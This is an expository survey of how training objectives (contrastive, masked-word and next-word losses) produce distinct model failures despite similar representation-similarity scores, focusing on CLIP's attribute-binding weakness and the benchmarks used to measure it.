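# Failures specific to a training objective in models with similar representations

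## Training objectives, representations and similarity scores

A training objective, or loss, is the quantity that training a machine-learning model aims to reduce. Two models with different objectives can represent the same inputs similarly, at least according to the scores researchers use to compare them, and still fail in different ways. For example, models that match images with text confuse which attribute goes with which object, models that fill in hidden words are poor at writing text, and models that predict the next word do worse when the right answer is improbable. Whether the objective causes each failure, and whether a similarity score could have revealed it, depends on how a few terms are defined.

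The caption "a red car and a blue dog" is true of an image that shows a red car next to a blue dog. Swapping the colours gives "a blue car and a red dog", which uses exactly the same words but is false. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, uses this pair to introduce a well-documented weakness of CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, and its descendants: they score the false caption nearly as high as the true one, and sometimes higher. Such a false caption is called a *swap caption*. To reject it, a model needs *binding*, a record of which attribute belongs to which object, because a list of the objects and colours in the image fits both captions equally well. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, built 28,748 test items of this kind about attributes, each with one image and two captions, so guessing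 scores 50%.

### Three losses

CLIP is a *dual encoder*. One network turns the image into a vector, another turns the caption into a vector, and the score of the pair is the inner product of the two vectors. Neither network ever sees the other's input. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, 32,768 pairs at a time. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N \times N$ ways of putting an image with a caption, and the model's task is to pick out the $N$ that really occurred. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the contrastive loss in full. With $s_{ij}$ for the scaled score of image $i$ with caption $j$, it comes to

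$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik})}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ki})}\right)$$

$N$ is again the number of pairs in the batch, caption $i$ is the one that belongs to image $i$, and $k$ runs over the whole batch. The scaled score $s_{ij}$ is $t$ times the inner product of the vectors for image $i$ and caption $j$. Both vectors have length 1, so their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. The model learns the positive number $t$ along with its other parameters, and $t$ sets how much a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities. The left-hand fraction is the model's probability for the right caption for image $i$ among all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is its probability for the right image for caption $i$ among all the images. A model that scored every pairing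 alike would have a loss of $\log N$, about 10.4 at CLIP's batch size, and one that always put nearly all the probability on the true partner would have a loss close to 0.

To lower this loss, a model must score each image higher with its own caption than with the other captions in its batch, and each caption higher with its own image than with the other images. The loss treats all the other captions as wrong for the image, which Zhai and colleagues acknowledge is only roughly true of web data. Their variant, SigLIP, classifies each of the $N^2$ pairings separately as a match or a mismatch instead of comparing captions with each other, but the mismatched pairings still come from the same batch.

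The other two losses need only text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a *masked language model*. Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text at random. It puts a mask symbol in place of 80% of those, puts a random token in place of another 10%, leaves the last 10% alone, and asks the model for the original in every case. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, set out this objective beside next-word prediction in a single notation. For a text $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ and its corrupted copy $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$, the masked-word loss is

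$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

The subscript $t$ marks a position in the text and is unrelated to the $t$ in the contrastive loss. $M$ is the set of positions picked for prediction, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})$ is the probability the model gives the original word at position $t$ after seeing the corrupted text. To lower the loss, a model must predict each missing word from the remaining text on both sides of it. The sum scores each missing word separately, which causes no problem when the model fills one gap but can when it writes a sentence.

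An *autoregressive model*, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, minimises the next-word loss:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \mathbf{x}_{<t})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{<t}$ means all the words before position $t$. By the product rule of probability, the sum is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text as a whole. To lower it, a model must put high probability on whatever word actually comes next.

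A masked model and a next-word model both receive the caption "a red car and a blue dog" without the picture. If "red" is hidden, the masked model predicts it from "a … car and a blue dog". The next-word model has to predict "red" from "a" alone, and "car" from "a red".

All three losses use a softmax, which exponentiates inner products between vectors and divides each result by the sum over a set of candidates. In the language models, each inner product is between a vector for the context and a learned vector for a word in the vocabulary. The losses differ in their set of candidates and in the input the model can use for its prediction. CLIP's candidates are the captions or images in one batch, while BERT's are the roughly 30,000 entries in its vocabulary.

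Architecture partly determines which parts of the input a model can use. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller version of BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model, and describe the two architectures as nearly identical except that each position in GPT can draw only on positions to its left. GPT needs this restriction because a next-word predictor with access to both sides could copy the answer. A change of objective can therefore force a change of architecture, and anyone attributing a failure to the objective alone has to account for that.

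### Representation, readout and linear probe

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a *representation* as a function that assigns a vector of numbers to each input. A single network contains many representations, because every layer computes one and a language model also computes one for every word position. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to choose which representations to compare, and the choice can affect the result. Huh and colleagues found some similarity between language and vision models when they averaged the language model's vectors over all the words of a caption, but no strong signal when they used only the vector at the last word.

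The *readout* is the step that turns a representation into behaviour. In CLIP it is the cosine comparison, which selects the caption whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image vector. In a language model it is the softmax over the vocabulary and a rule for picking a word from the resulting distribution. A model can go wrong in either the representation or the readout. For example, the vector for a photograph may contain no information about which object is red, or it may contain that information in a form that the cosine with a caption vector does not detect.

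Researchers separate these cases with a *linear probe*. They freeze the model, collect its vectors for inputs with known labels, and train a linear classifier on the vectors. For the running example, the inputs could be images of red cars with blue dogs and of blue cars with red dogs, and the probe would have to distinguish the two kinds of scene in images it wasn't trained on. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the information and a weighted sum of their entries is enough to extract it, but the model's own readout may not use it.

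A probe that fails is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of language models to test whether the step from a fact to its reversed statement had a recognisable direction. Where probe accuracy stayed near chance (50%), they concluded that there was no *linear* signature, but left open that there might be a nonlinear one.

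### Linear CKA and neighbour overlap

Comparing two models' vectors entry by entry isn't meaningful, because the vectors may differ in length and entries at the same position have no particular relation to each other. Researchers usually give both models the same inputs and measure whether the relationships among the resulting vectors are similar in the two models.

*Linear CKA*, short for centred kernel alignment, does this with inner products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put one model's vectors for $n$ inputs into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other model's into the rows of $Y$, then subtract from each column its mean. The score is

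$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For each model, write out the $n \times n$ table of inner products between every pair of centred inputs, read each table as one long vector, and take the cosine between the two. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the tables are proportional.

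Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves their table of inner products unchanged, and multiplying all the vectors by the same positive number only rescales the table. Linear CKA therefore ignores both changes. It also ignores reordering the neurons, which is a special case of rotation if rotations include reflections. Stretching features by different amounts does change the score. If a representation has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, tripling one gives a linear CKA of 0.78 between the original and stretched versions, although a linear readout could undo the stretch exactly by dividing one of its weights by three.

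Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to behave this way. They proved that a score unchanged by every invertible linear map gives the same value for any two full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also argued that the relative sizes of directions are informative, since networks with different random starting points develop similar large directions.

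*Neighbour overlap* discards more information. It is the fraction of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models share, averaged over all inputs. If seven of the ten images nearest to the photograph of the car and the dog are the same in both models, that photograph contributes 0.7. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change this score either. Nor does any other distortion that leaves each input with the same $k$ neighbours, however much their order or the distances change. Stretching one direction can bring in new neighbours, though, so neighbour overlap does not ignore linear maps in general.

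### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap to argue that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave. In the analogy, images and captions are shadows of the same world, which capable models recover.

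Part of their evidence came from comparing 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with $k = 10$. They measured ability with linear probes on 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if a model reached 80% of the best score among the 78. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. This is weaker support for convergence across *objectives* than it may appear, because 60 of the 78 were fairly small networks trained on images with contrastive losses, and these differed mostly in their training data.

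The comparison between vision and language models is more directly relevant to training objectives. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to next-word predictors from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, then measured how much the neighbours of each image overlapped with the neighbours of its caption. The vision models had been trained to classify images, reconstruct hidden patches, match views of an image or, in CLIP's case, match images to text. The overlap with vision models was greater for language models that were better at predicting text. It was greatest for CLIP, as expected, since CLIP was trained with captions, and it fell when CLIP was trained further on image classification.

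Agreement was still low. Overlap rose to 0.16 out of 1, which means the two models shared between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated representations would share about 0.1 of a neighbour, so the agreement is more than chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They had found only a very weak trend with CKA.

Huh and colleagues explained convergence by arguing that each additional task rules out some representations, so that few remain that serve many tasks at once. They added that larger models are more likely to contain the best representation among their possible solutions, and that training favours simple solutions. They also derived convergence mathematically for certain contrastive learners in an idealised world. In these learners, the inner product of two observations' representations comes to reflect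 how much more often the observations occur together than chance predicts. The derivation requires every observation to preserve all the information in the underlying event, which a short caption does not do. They acknowledge that the strict argument fails for observations that lose information.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They pointed out that wide networks get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated, and that reporting the best match among many layers raises the scores of deep ones. They recomputed the scores after shuffling which image went with which caption, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. For images and captions, the correlation between linear CKA and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85.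 They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the local scale is not what matters, because models also increasingly agree on a global property, the links of the shortest network that joins all the inputs. They agree much less on distances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further with a philosophical objection, arguing that scores built on covariance cannot establish what a representation is about and risk mistaking spurious correlation for shared content.

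*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation of why models agree about which inputs are neighbours. It treats a representation as approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each attribute of the input, so inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any good model. The weights may depend on the training objective, which would fit an earlier finding that models with similar objectives are more alike. However, if the attributes are simply "red", "blue", "car" and "dog", then "a red car and a blue dog" has the same attributes as "a blue car and a red dog". Two models could therefore agree closely about neighbours even if neither represented which object was red.

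## What makes a failure specific to an objective

When two models fail in different ways, their objectives are only one possible reason. The models usually differ in training data and architecture as well, and people may be using different methods to get answers out of them. An *objective-specific blind spot* is a systematic failure that follows from the training objective and changes when the objective changes and everything else stays the same. To count as one, a failure has to pass four tests:

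1. Someone who knows the loss can derive the failure before seeing it.
2. Changing the loss while keeping the data, architecture and model size fixed changes the failure.
3. The failure survives larger models and more of the same training.
4. Models trained with other objectives do not have it.

Changing only the loss is the most informative test and the hardest to run. Most published comparisons change more than the loss, so researchers often have to rely on the other tests as well.

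### Deriving failures from the training problem

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where language models would fail by analyzing the problem they are trained to solve. They call this the teleological approach. It comes from cognitive science, where the psychologist John Anderson argued that the problem a cognitive system solves consists of its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, these are the training task, the training data and the architecture.

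McCoy and colleagues compare this with explaining animals by what they evolved to do. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and must find them again, do better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Someone could have predicted this knowing only how the two birds feed. Quirks appear when an animal faces a problem it did not evolve for. Human backs ache partly because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, which is a change of task. A taste for fatty food was useful when fat was scarce and does harm now that doughnuts are cheap, which is a change of environment. The blind spot in the eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, comes from architecture. An objective-specific blind spot is more like back pain than like the eye's blind spot, because it comes from a change of task rather than from architecture.

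Their derivation for language models starts from the fact that a next-word predictor favours the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Suppose the task is to reverse a list of words. Only one output is correct, so $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})$ should be zero for all the others, and $P(\text{output})$, which measures how common the output is as a piece of text, should make no difference. But a trained network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so several candidates remain, and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better on such tasks when the right answer is probable text. They also predicted a smaller effect from the probability of the input, which should matter only where the model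 needs experience with that particular input. Their experiments with ciphers, counting and other simple tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supported both predictions.

An ordinary evaluation could easily have missed this, because someone testing whether a model can decode a cipher would normally encrypt sentences from real text, and few of those are improbable.

All these predictions are that X is harder than Y, not that the model cannot do X. McCoy and colleagues count any setting that shows the predicted gap as support, even if the gap disappears in other settings where the model gets everything right. This makes the claim easy to support and rather hard to refute, which is one reason to ask for more than a derivation. They also warn that an analysis of a model's goal may be wrong, and that theirs left out the later training that teaches models to follow instructions.

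A derivation is worth more if it predicts a failure than if it explains one already observed. Researchers observed *reversal failure*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer "B is ..." with A, before they could derive it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier proof for a simplified one-layer next-word model. In that model, the probability of the fact in its original direction approaches one, while the probability of the reversed fact never rises above chance. Such an explanation can still be useful if it implies something new, for instance that the failure should disappear if training makes the model predict A from B.

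### Changing only the loss

In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) came close to the ideal comparison for image-text models. They trained contrastive models and captioners, which generate a caption word by word from the image, on the same billion image-text pairs and for the same number of examples. The smaller captioner and its contrastive counterpart were similar in size (192 million and 197 million parameters) and compute (454 and 444 chip-hours per billion examples). The captioners did better on tests of word order and attributes. However, a captioner's text network receives information about the image while it processes the words, whereas the contrastive models are dual encoders, which process text separately from images. Because the loss and architecture both changed, this comparison alone cannot separate their effects.

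For language models, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) varies only the order of prediction. The data stay the same, and so does the architecture, except for the left-to-right restriction that next-word prediction needs. The autoregressive models predict words from left to right, and the masked diffusion models, which learn to generate text by repeatedly filling in missing words, predict them in random order.

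Another option is to keep the model and change only which words it has to predict, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did for reversal failure. Their masked language models answered 60% to 100% of reversed questions correctly, depending on the dataset. When they never masked A during training, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. This is cleaner evidence than their comparison between objectives, where the models also differed in size on three of four datasets: BERT had 340 million parameters and Google's Gemma had 4 billion.

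It isn't always clear whether a change to training creates a new objective. Tschannen and colleagues improved their captioner by hiding the whole caption in 75% of the training examples and having the model predict all the words at once. They describe the objective as unchanged. But in those examples the model predicts each word from the image alone, instead of from the image and the preceding words, so the objective is new if an objective includes the input available for each prediction.

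### Scale and other objectives

GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on almost all of McCoy and colleagues' tasks but was still sensitive to probability. The failure persisted across one increase in scale, but that does not imply it would persist under perfect training. A next-word model that estimated every probability exactly would not favour a common wrong answer over the right one. Similarly, Lo notes that a model with unlimited capacity that fully minimised the contrastive loss would bind attributes to objects. However, binding lowers the loss so little that a model can come very close to the minimum without it. Reversal failure may be harder to eliminate, because if the model never has to predict A after B, the loss does not directly constrain that prediction.

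Naming the failure accurately requires comparing it across training objectives. The argument from Bayes' rule does not depend on reading from left to right. A masked diffusion model also fills gaps with probable words, so it should show the same bias. If the derivation is right, probability sensitivity comes from training on the probability of text in general, and comparing next-word models with masked models might not reveal it.

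### Data, architecture, interface and decoding

Each competing explanation implies a way to fix the failure without changing the loss. If the training captions never mentioned two objects of different colours, a model would have no examples from which to learn which colour belongs to which object, and adding such captions should help. However, the effects of data and loss cannot always be separated. The loss biases the model towards common answers, and the corpus determines which answers are common. The model favours 30 over 29 because 30 is more common in text, and it should favour 29 if trained on a corpus where 29 was more common.

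Adding swap captions to a contrastive batch is a less clear case, because it both supplies new text and changes the set of candidates the model has to tell apart. Lo measured 18 models against a theoretical limit on how far apart a text encoder can place a caption and its swap. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with further training on swap captions, came closest to the limit. Lo could not attribute this result to the swap captions alone, because NegCLIP also differed in its training data and in how much of the network the further training adjusted.

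An architecture is at fault if no setting of its weights could do the task. For example, a text encoder that ignored word order would give "a red car and a blue dog" the same vector as "a blue car and a red dog", whatever loss it was trained with. Dual encoders in general have no such limit for simple scenes. Lo shows that suitable vectors for scenes of $k$ objects exist with as few as $2k$ dimensions, and CLIP has 512. Their existence does not guarantee that training under any particular loss would find them.

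A failure caused by a missing interface is easier to recognise. CLIP can score captions but has no output for writing them, so its failure to write captions isn't evidence about what it has learned. Tschannen and colleagues trained a new text decoder on frozen image representations. With this decoder, OpenAI's CLIP scored 118.4 on a standard measure of caption quality, slightly above the 117.9 scored by their own best captioner in the same comparison.

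A decoding rule chooses words from the model's probabilities, and a bad rule gives bad results even though the probabilities are sound. Replacing the rule removes the failure without changing the weights, so the failure was one of performance rather than competence.

### Hard cases

BERT gives probabilities for hidden words but has no built-in procedure for writing text. Anyone who wants a paragraph from it has to decide how many words to hide, in what order to fill them in and whether to revise them. Until someone makes those choices, BERT's inability to write reflects only the missing procedure. Once a procedure exists, bad text could be due to the model, the procedure or both. It is evidence of a problem with the objective only if the text stays bad under many reasonable procedures and improves when the loss changes. Masked diffusion models offer such a change, since their training draws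 a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each example, while BERT's training always selects 15% of the tokens. If this change alone fixed generation, the problem would be BERT's particular version of the loss, not predicting hidden words in general.

A captioner can pass a caption test without seeing the image. Let $c$ be the true caption, $c'$ the false one and $I$ the image. The captioner prefers the true caption when the left-hand side here is positive:

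$$\log\frac{p(c\mid I)}{p(c'\mid I)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(I\mid c)}{p(I\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right does not involve the image. If the captions are "a brown dog and a blue car" and "a blue dog and a brown car", the term favours the first caption whatever the picture shows. Lo points out that part of ARO, the benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, uses ungrammatical shuffles as its false captions, which a model can reject from the text alone. A captioner that succeeds this way may still have CLIP's blind spot. Its success arguably reflects a bias of its own objective, because the same term would push it towards the wrong caption whenever that caption was more ordinary English. Checking for this requires a control captioner that receives no image.

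The last case is a next-word predictor trained further by reinforcement learning to solve problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early example, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on one cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens for the rarer second-letter version, so accuracy alone can make a blind spot seem to have disappeared.

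The model was trained with reinforcement learning in addition to next-word prediction, so the remaining sensitivity has more than one possible source. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may arise whenever a statistical predictor generates text, or that the model may favour probable answers when it chooses between lines of reasoning. They conclude that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has gone through. When a model has been trained on a sequence of objectives, attributing a failure to one of them requires varying that stage alone.

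### The central argument

With blind spots defined in this way, the argument about similarity scores has four premises:

1. Models trained with different objectives have similar representations by standard scores.
2. These models fail in systematically different ways.
3. The difference in objective causes the difference in failures.
4. The scores do not register that difference.

High similarity between two models therefore does not show that the choice of objective is unimportant. One well-established pair of models would be enough to support this conclusion, even if some differences in objective produce no blind spot.

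Premise 1 would fail if the similarity disappeared after a proper correction for chance. Gröger and colleagues found that much of the trend in linear CKA disappears. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces at least some of that loss to how the correction treats the best match among many layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 between size and CKA into one of −0.85. Comparing fixed layers instead preserved the trend's direction. The question of global convergence is therefore still open, and the premise is safer for neighbour overlap.

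"Similar" also has to mean more alike than chance but less alike than two models with the same objective. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models and found that they clustered more clearly by objective than by architecture or size. Objective and training data were partly confounded in their sample, because only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets.

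Premise 2 would fail if models with different objectives made the same errors when tested on the same items, or if a model's errors changed at random each time it was retrained from a new starting point. A matched experiment would count against premise 3 if changing the loss left the failure unchanged, or if new data removed the failure under the old loss.

Premise 4 is the easiest to challenge with existing evidence. Ciernik and colleagues found that on image datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, less similar models had larger gaps in accuracy, so the similarity scores do carry some information about behaviour there. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of models did well despite having dissimilar representations. A gap in overall accuracy is also much coarser than a specific failure, such as a failure of binding.

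In theory, similarity scores should miss some differences between networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks that compute $W_2W_1x$, where $x$ is the input and $W_1x$ is the hidden representation. Changing only $W_2$ can change the output completely, but it leaves the hidden representation identical, so any similarity score on that representation is perfect. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the representation but not the output. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes the related philosophical point that what a representation is about depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. But Braun and colleagues also proved that networks robust to noise in their weights must use representations that reflect the task, so similarity may be more informative about trained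 networks than about arbitrary ones.

Premise 4 could be challenged directly by comparing two models, only one of which binds attributes to objects, on images of red cars with blue dogs and blue cars with red dogs. If their similarity score were much lower on these images but high on ordinary photographs, the score could detect the difference in binding, and the problem would be the choice of inputs.

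## How contrastive image-text models confuse which word goes with which object

Most of the evidence that CLIP and its relatives fail at binding comes from tests that use swap captions. Researchers call the failure *bag-of-words behaviour* because the model seems to treat a caption or an image as an unordered collection of concepts. Several of the best-known tests are flawed. A test's scores are suspect if a model can pass it without binding or fail it for reasons unrelated to binding.

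### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a set of 400 items that four experts assembled by hand. Each item has two photographs and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug".

A model scores all four combinations of an item's two photographs and two captions. It gets the text score if each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. It gets the image score if each caption scores higher with its own photograph, and the group score if it gets both. Random scoring would get the text and image scores on 25% of items each. It would get the group score on 16.7%, because the two correct combinations have to be the top two of the four, which happens one time in six. CLIP's text, image and group scores were 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. People, who judged one combination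 at a time, scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%.

Two of CLIP's scores are below chance, but this doesn't mean that it prefers the wrong combinations. A model that scores one photograph higher with *both* captions fails the item, whatever else it has detected. Thrush and colleagues think this happened with photographs from the same series, where most models had a group score of 0. With $s(c, I)$ for the score of caption $c$ with image $I$, a comparison that avoids the problem is

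$$s(c_0, I_0) + s(c_1, I_1) > s(c_0, I_1) + s(c_1, I_0)$$

The correct combinations are on the left. A general preference for one photograph or caption adds the same amount to both sides, so it cancels out, and chance accuracy is 50%.

A second problem is that many items need skills other than binding. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, found that only 171 of the 400 items tested composition directly. In 38 of the others, something essential was small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's image and group scores were 0 on these. One item requires reading the French words for hot and cold in the picture. According to a summary of this work in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning.

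CLIP did not do well on the 171 straightforward items either. It beat chance on all three scores in only one group, where reordering the words changes their meaning, as in "banana split", so no binding is needed. Diwan and colleagues also had CLIP search all 800 captions for each photograph. It ranked the right caption first for 27.4% of photographs and in the top two for 47.9%. This jump would make sense if CLIP often found the right pair of captions but couldn't tell which of the two was correct.

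Winoground provides little evidence that contrastive training in particular causes this confusion. Thrush and colleagues also tested models such as UNITER and VinVL, which process the image and caption together in one network and have other training objectives. These models also had group scores below chance, and the best of them, VinVL, scored 14.5%.

### ARO and text-only shortcuts

ARO, the benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, is more than a hundred times larger. Its attribute items contrast captions such as "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky", and CLIP got 62% of them right, where chance is 50%. The 23,937 relation items, where chance is also 50%, contrast captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger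 version of CLIP in *BindCLIP*, and it did no better, scoring 61.6% on attributes and 53.8% on relations. In a third part of ARO, the model has to pick the original caption over four shuffled versions of it, so chance is 20%.

A model could reject a caption that says grass is eating a horse without looking at the picture, because grass does not eat horses. Captions whose words have been shuffled into an ungrammatical order are even easier to reject. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models can do from the text alone. It compared two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, with 17 versions of CLIP on ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks. A text-only model did best on nine of the ten tasks.

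This flaw can't explain CLIP's low scores, since CLIP did badly even with the clues available. But it does undermine claims of improvement. NegCLIP, for example, scored 94% on swap captions made by the older methods but only 75% on the swaps in Hsieh and colleagues' benchmark.

### SugarCrepe

That benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items based on captioned photographs from the COCO collection. Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible false captions and checked by hand that they were false. They then removed items until the plausibility and grammar models both scored 50%. A false caption may replace something in the true one, add something to it, or swap two things within it. One example they gave ChatGPT changed a girl in a pink shirt with a blue umbrella to a girl in a blue shirt with a pink umbrella.

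Other text-only models could still use clues in the captions. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a caption-writing model on captions alone and chose whichever caption the model assigned a higher probability. The table gives the accuracy they report for this model and for CLIP, and the human accuracy from Hsieh and colleagues.

| What the false caption does | Items | CLIP | Model without images | People |
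|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces an object | 1,652 | 90.9% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Replaces an attribute | 788 | 80.0% | 70.8% | 99% |
| Replaces a relation | 1,406 | 69.2% | 74.2% | 97% |
| Swaps two objects | 246 | 61.4% | 75.2% | 99% |
| Swaps two attributes | 666 | 64.0% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Adds an object | 2,062 | 77.2% | 97.5% | 99% |
| Adds an attribute | 692 | 68.2% | 98.8% | 99% |

The model without images beat CLIP in five of the seven categories, including both kinds of swap. In the items with additions, the false caption is easy to spot because it is nearly always longer. Song and colleagues found only 35 such pairs with captions of the same length.

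A score in the high seventies on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps is therefore no evidence that a model binds attributes to objects. Udandarao and colleagues' model also serves as the image-free control needed to interpret a captioner's success on these tests.

CLIP scores low on swaps, and model size didn't help much. The largest of the 17 models, with 2.5 billion parameters, reached 75% on attribute swaps but only 62% on object swaps. These results have little effect on the overall SugarCrepe score because swaps make up only 12% of the items.

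### Newer models on the same tests

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, ran both benchmarks on newer dual encoders, including Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP 2, both from 2025. They also ran SugarCrepe++, which adds a second true caption, worded differently, to each item. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the second caption prevents a model from succeeding just by noticing which words differ.

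| Model | Winoground, group score | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 7.5% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| SigLIP (SO400M) | 12.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (SO400M) | 15.2% | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| MetaCLIP 2 (H/14) | 11.0% | 80.2% | 69.3% |

SigLIP 2 improves on CLIP everywhere but is still below chance on Winoground. Its respectable SugarCrepe score is weak evidence of binding, because Udandarao and colleagues' text-only model averaged about 79% across the categories, and about 82% after further training on COCO captions. Some of the progress on SugarCrepe may also come from overlap with training data, since many methods for improving binding train on COCO, the source of the benchmark's photographs and true captions.

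### Controlled scenes

Computer-generated scenes avoid many of these problems because the experimenter decides which objects and colours appear. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) used rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours to test whether CLIP could choose the correct label from five. CLIP chose correctly more than 92% of the time when the image contained a single object.

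With two objects in the picture, CLIP's accuracy fell to 27%, 7% and 31% on three sets of colour-shape combinations. Suppose the picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, and the labels are "yellow sphere", "yellow cube", "red sphere", "blue cube" and "purple cylinder". A model that detects the colours and shapes but not how they go together can rule out the last two labels. It then has to guess among the other three, and should be right about 33% of the time. CLIP's scores of 27% and 31% are close to that. The 7% comes from a set with only two correct labels, so it may reflect a bias against those labels. CLIP got either the colour or the shape right in more than 98% of its errors, which fits the same explanation.

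Lewis and colleagues found something similar with spatial relations. CLIP scored between 0% and 27% on labels such as "cube behind sphere", where chance was again 20%. It never chose a label with the wrong objects. Half of its errors put the objects in the wrong order, and the other half used the opposite relation.

In the simplest version of the test, the model chooses between only the true caption and its swap. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) ran it on three synthetic datasets in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. CLIP's accuracy was 0.56 on CLEVR, 0.51 on PUG:SPAR and 0.50 on PUG:SPARE. CLEVR contains plain coloured shapes. PUG:SPAR contains animals, but certain attributes always appear on the left and others on the right, so a model could use position instead of binding. Koishigarina and colleagues built PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut. CLIP's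 accuracy was near chance on both PUG datasets, although linear probes on its image and text vectors recovered which attribute belonged to which object.

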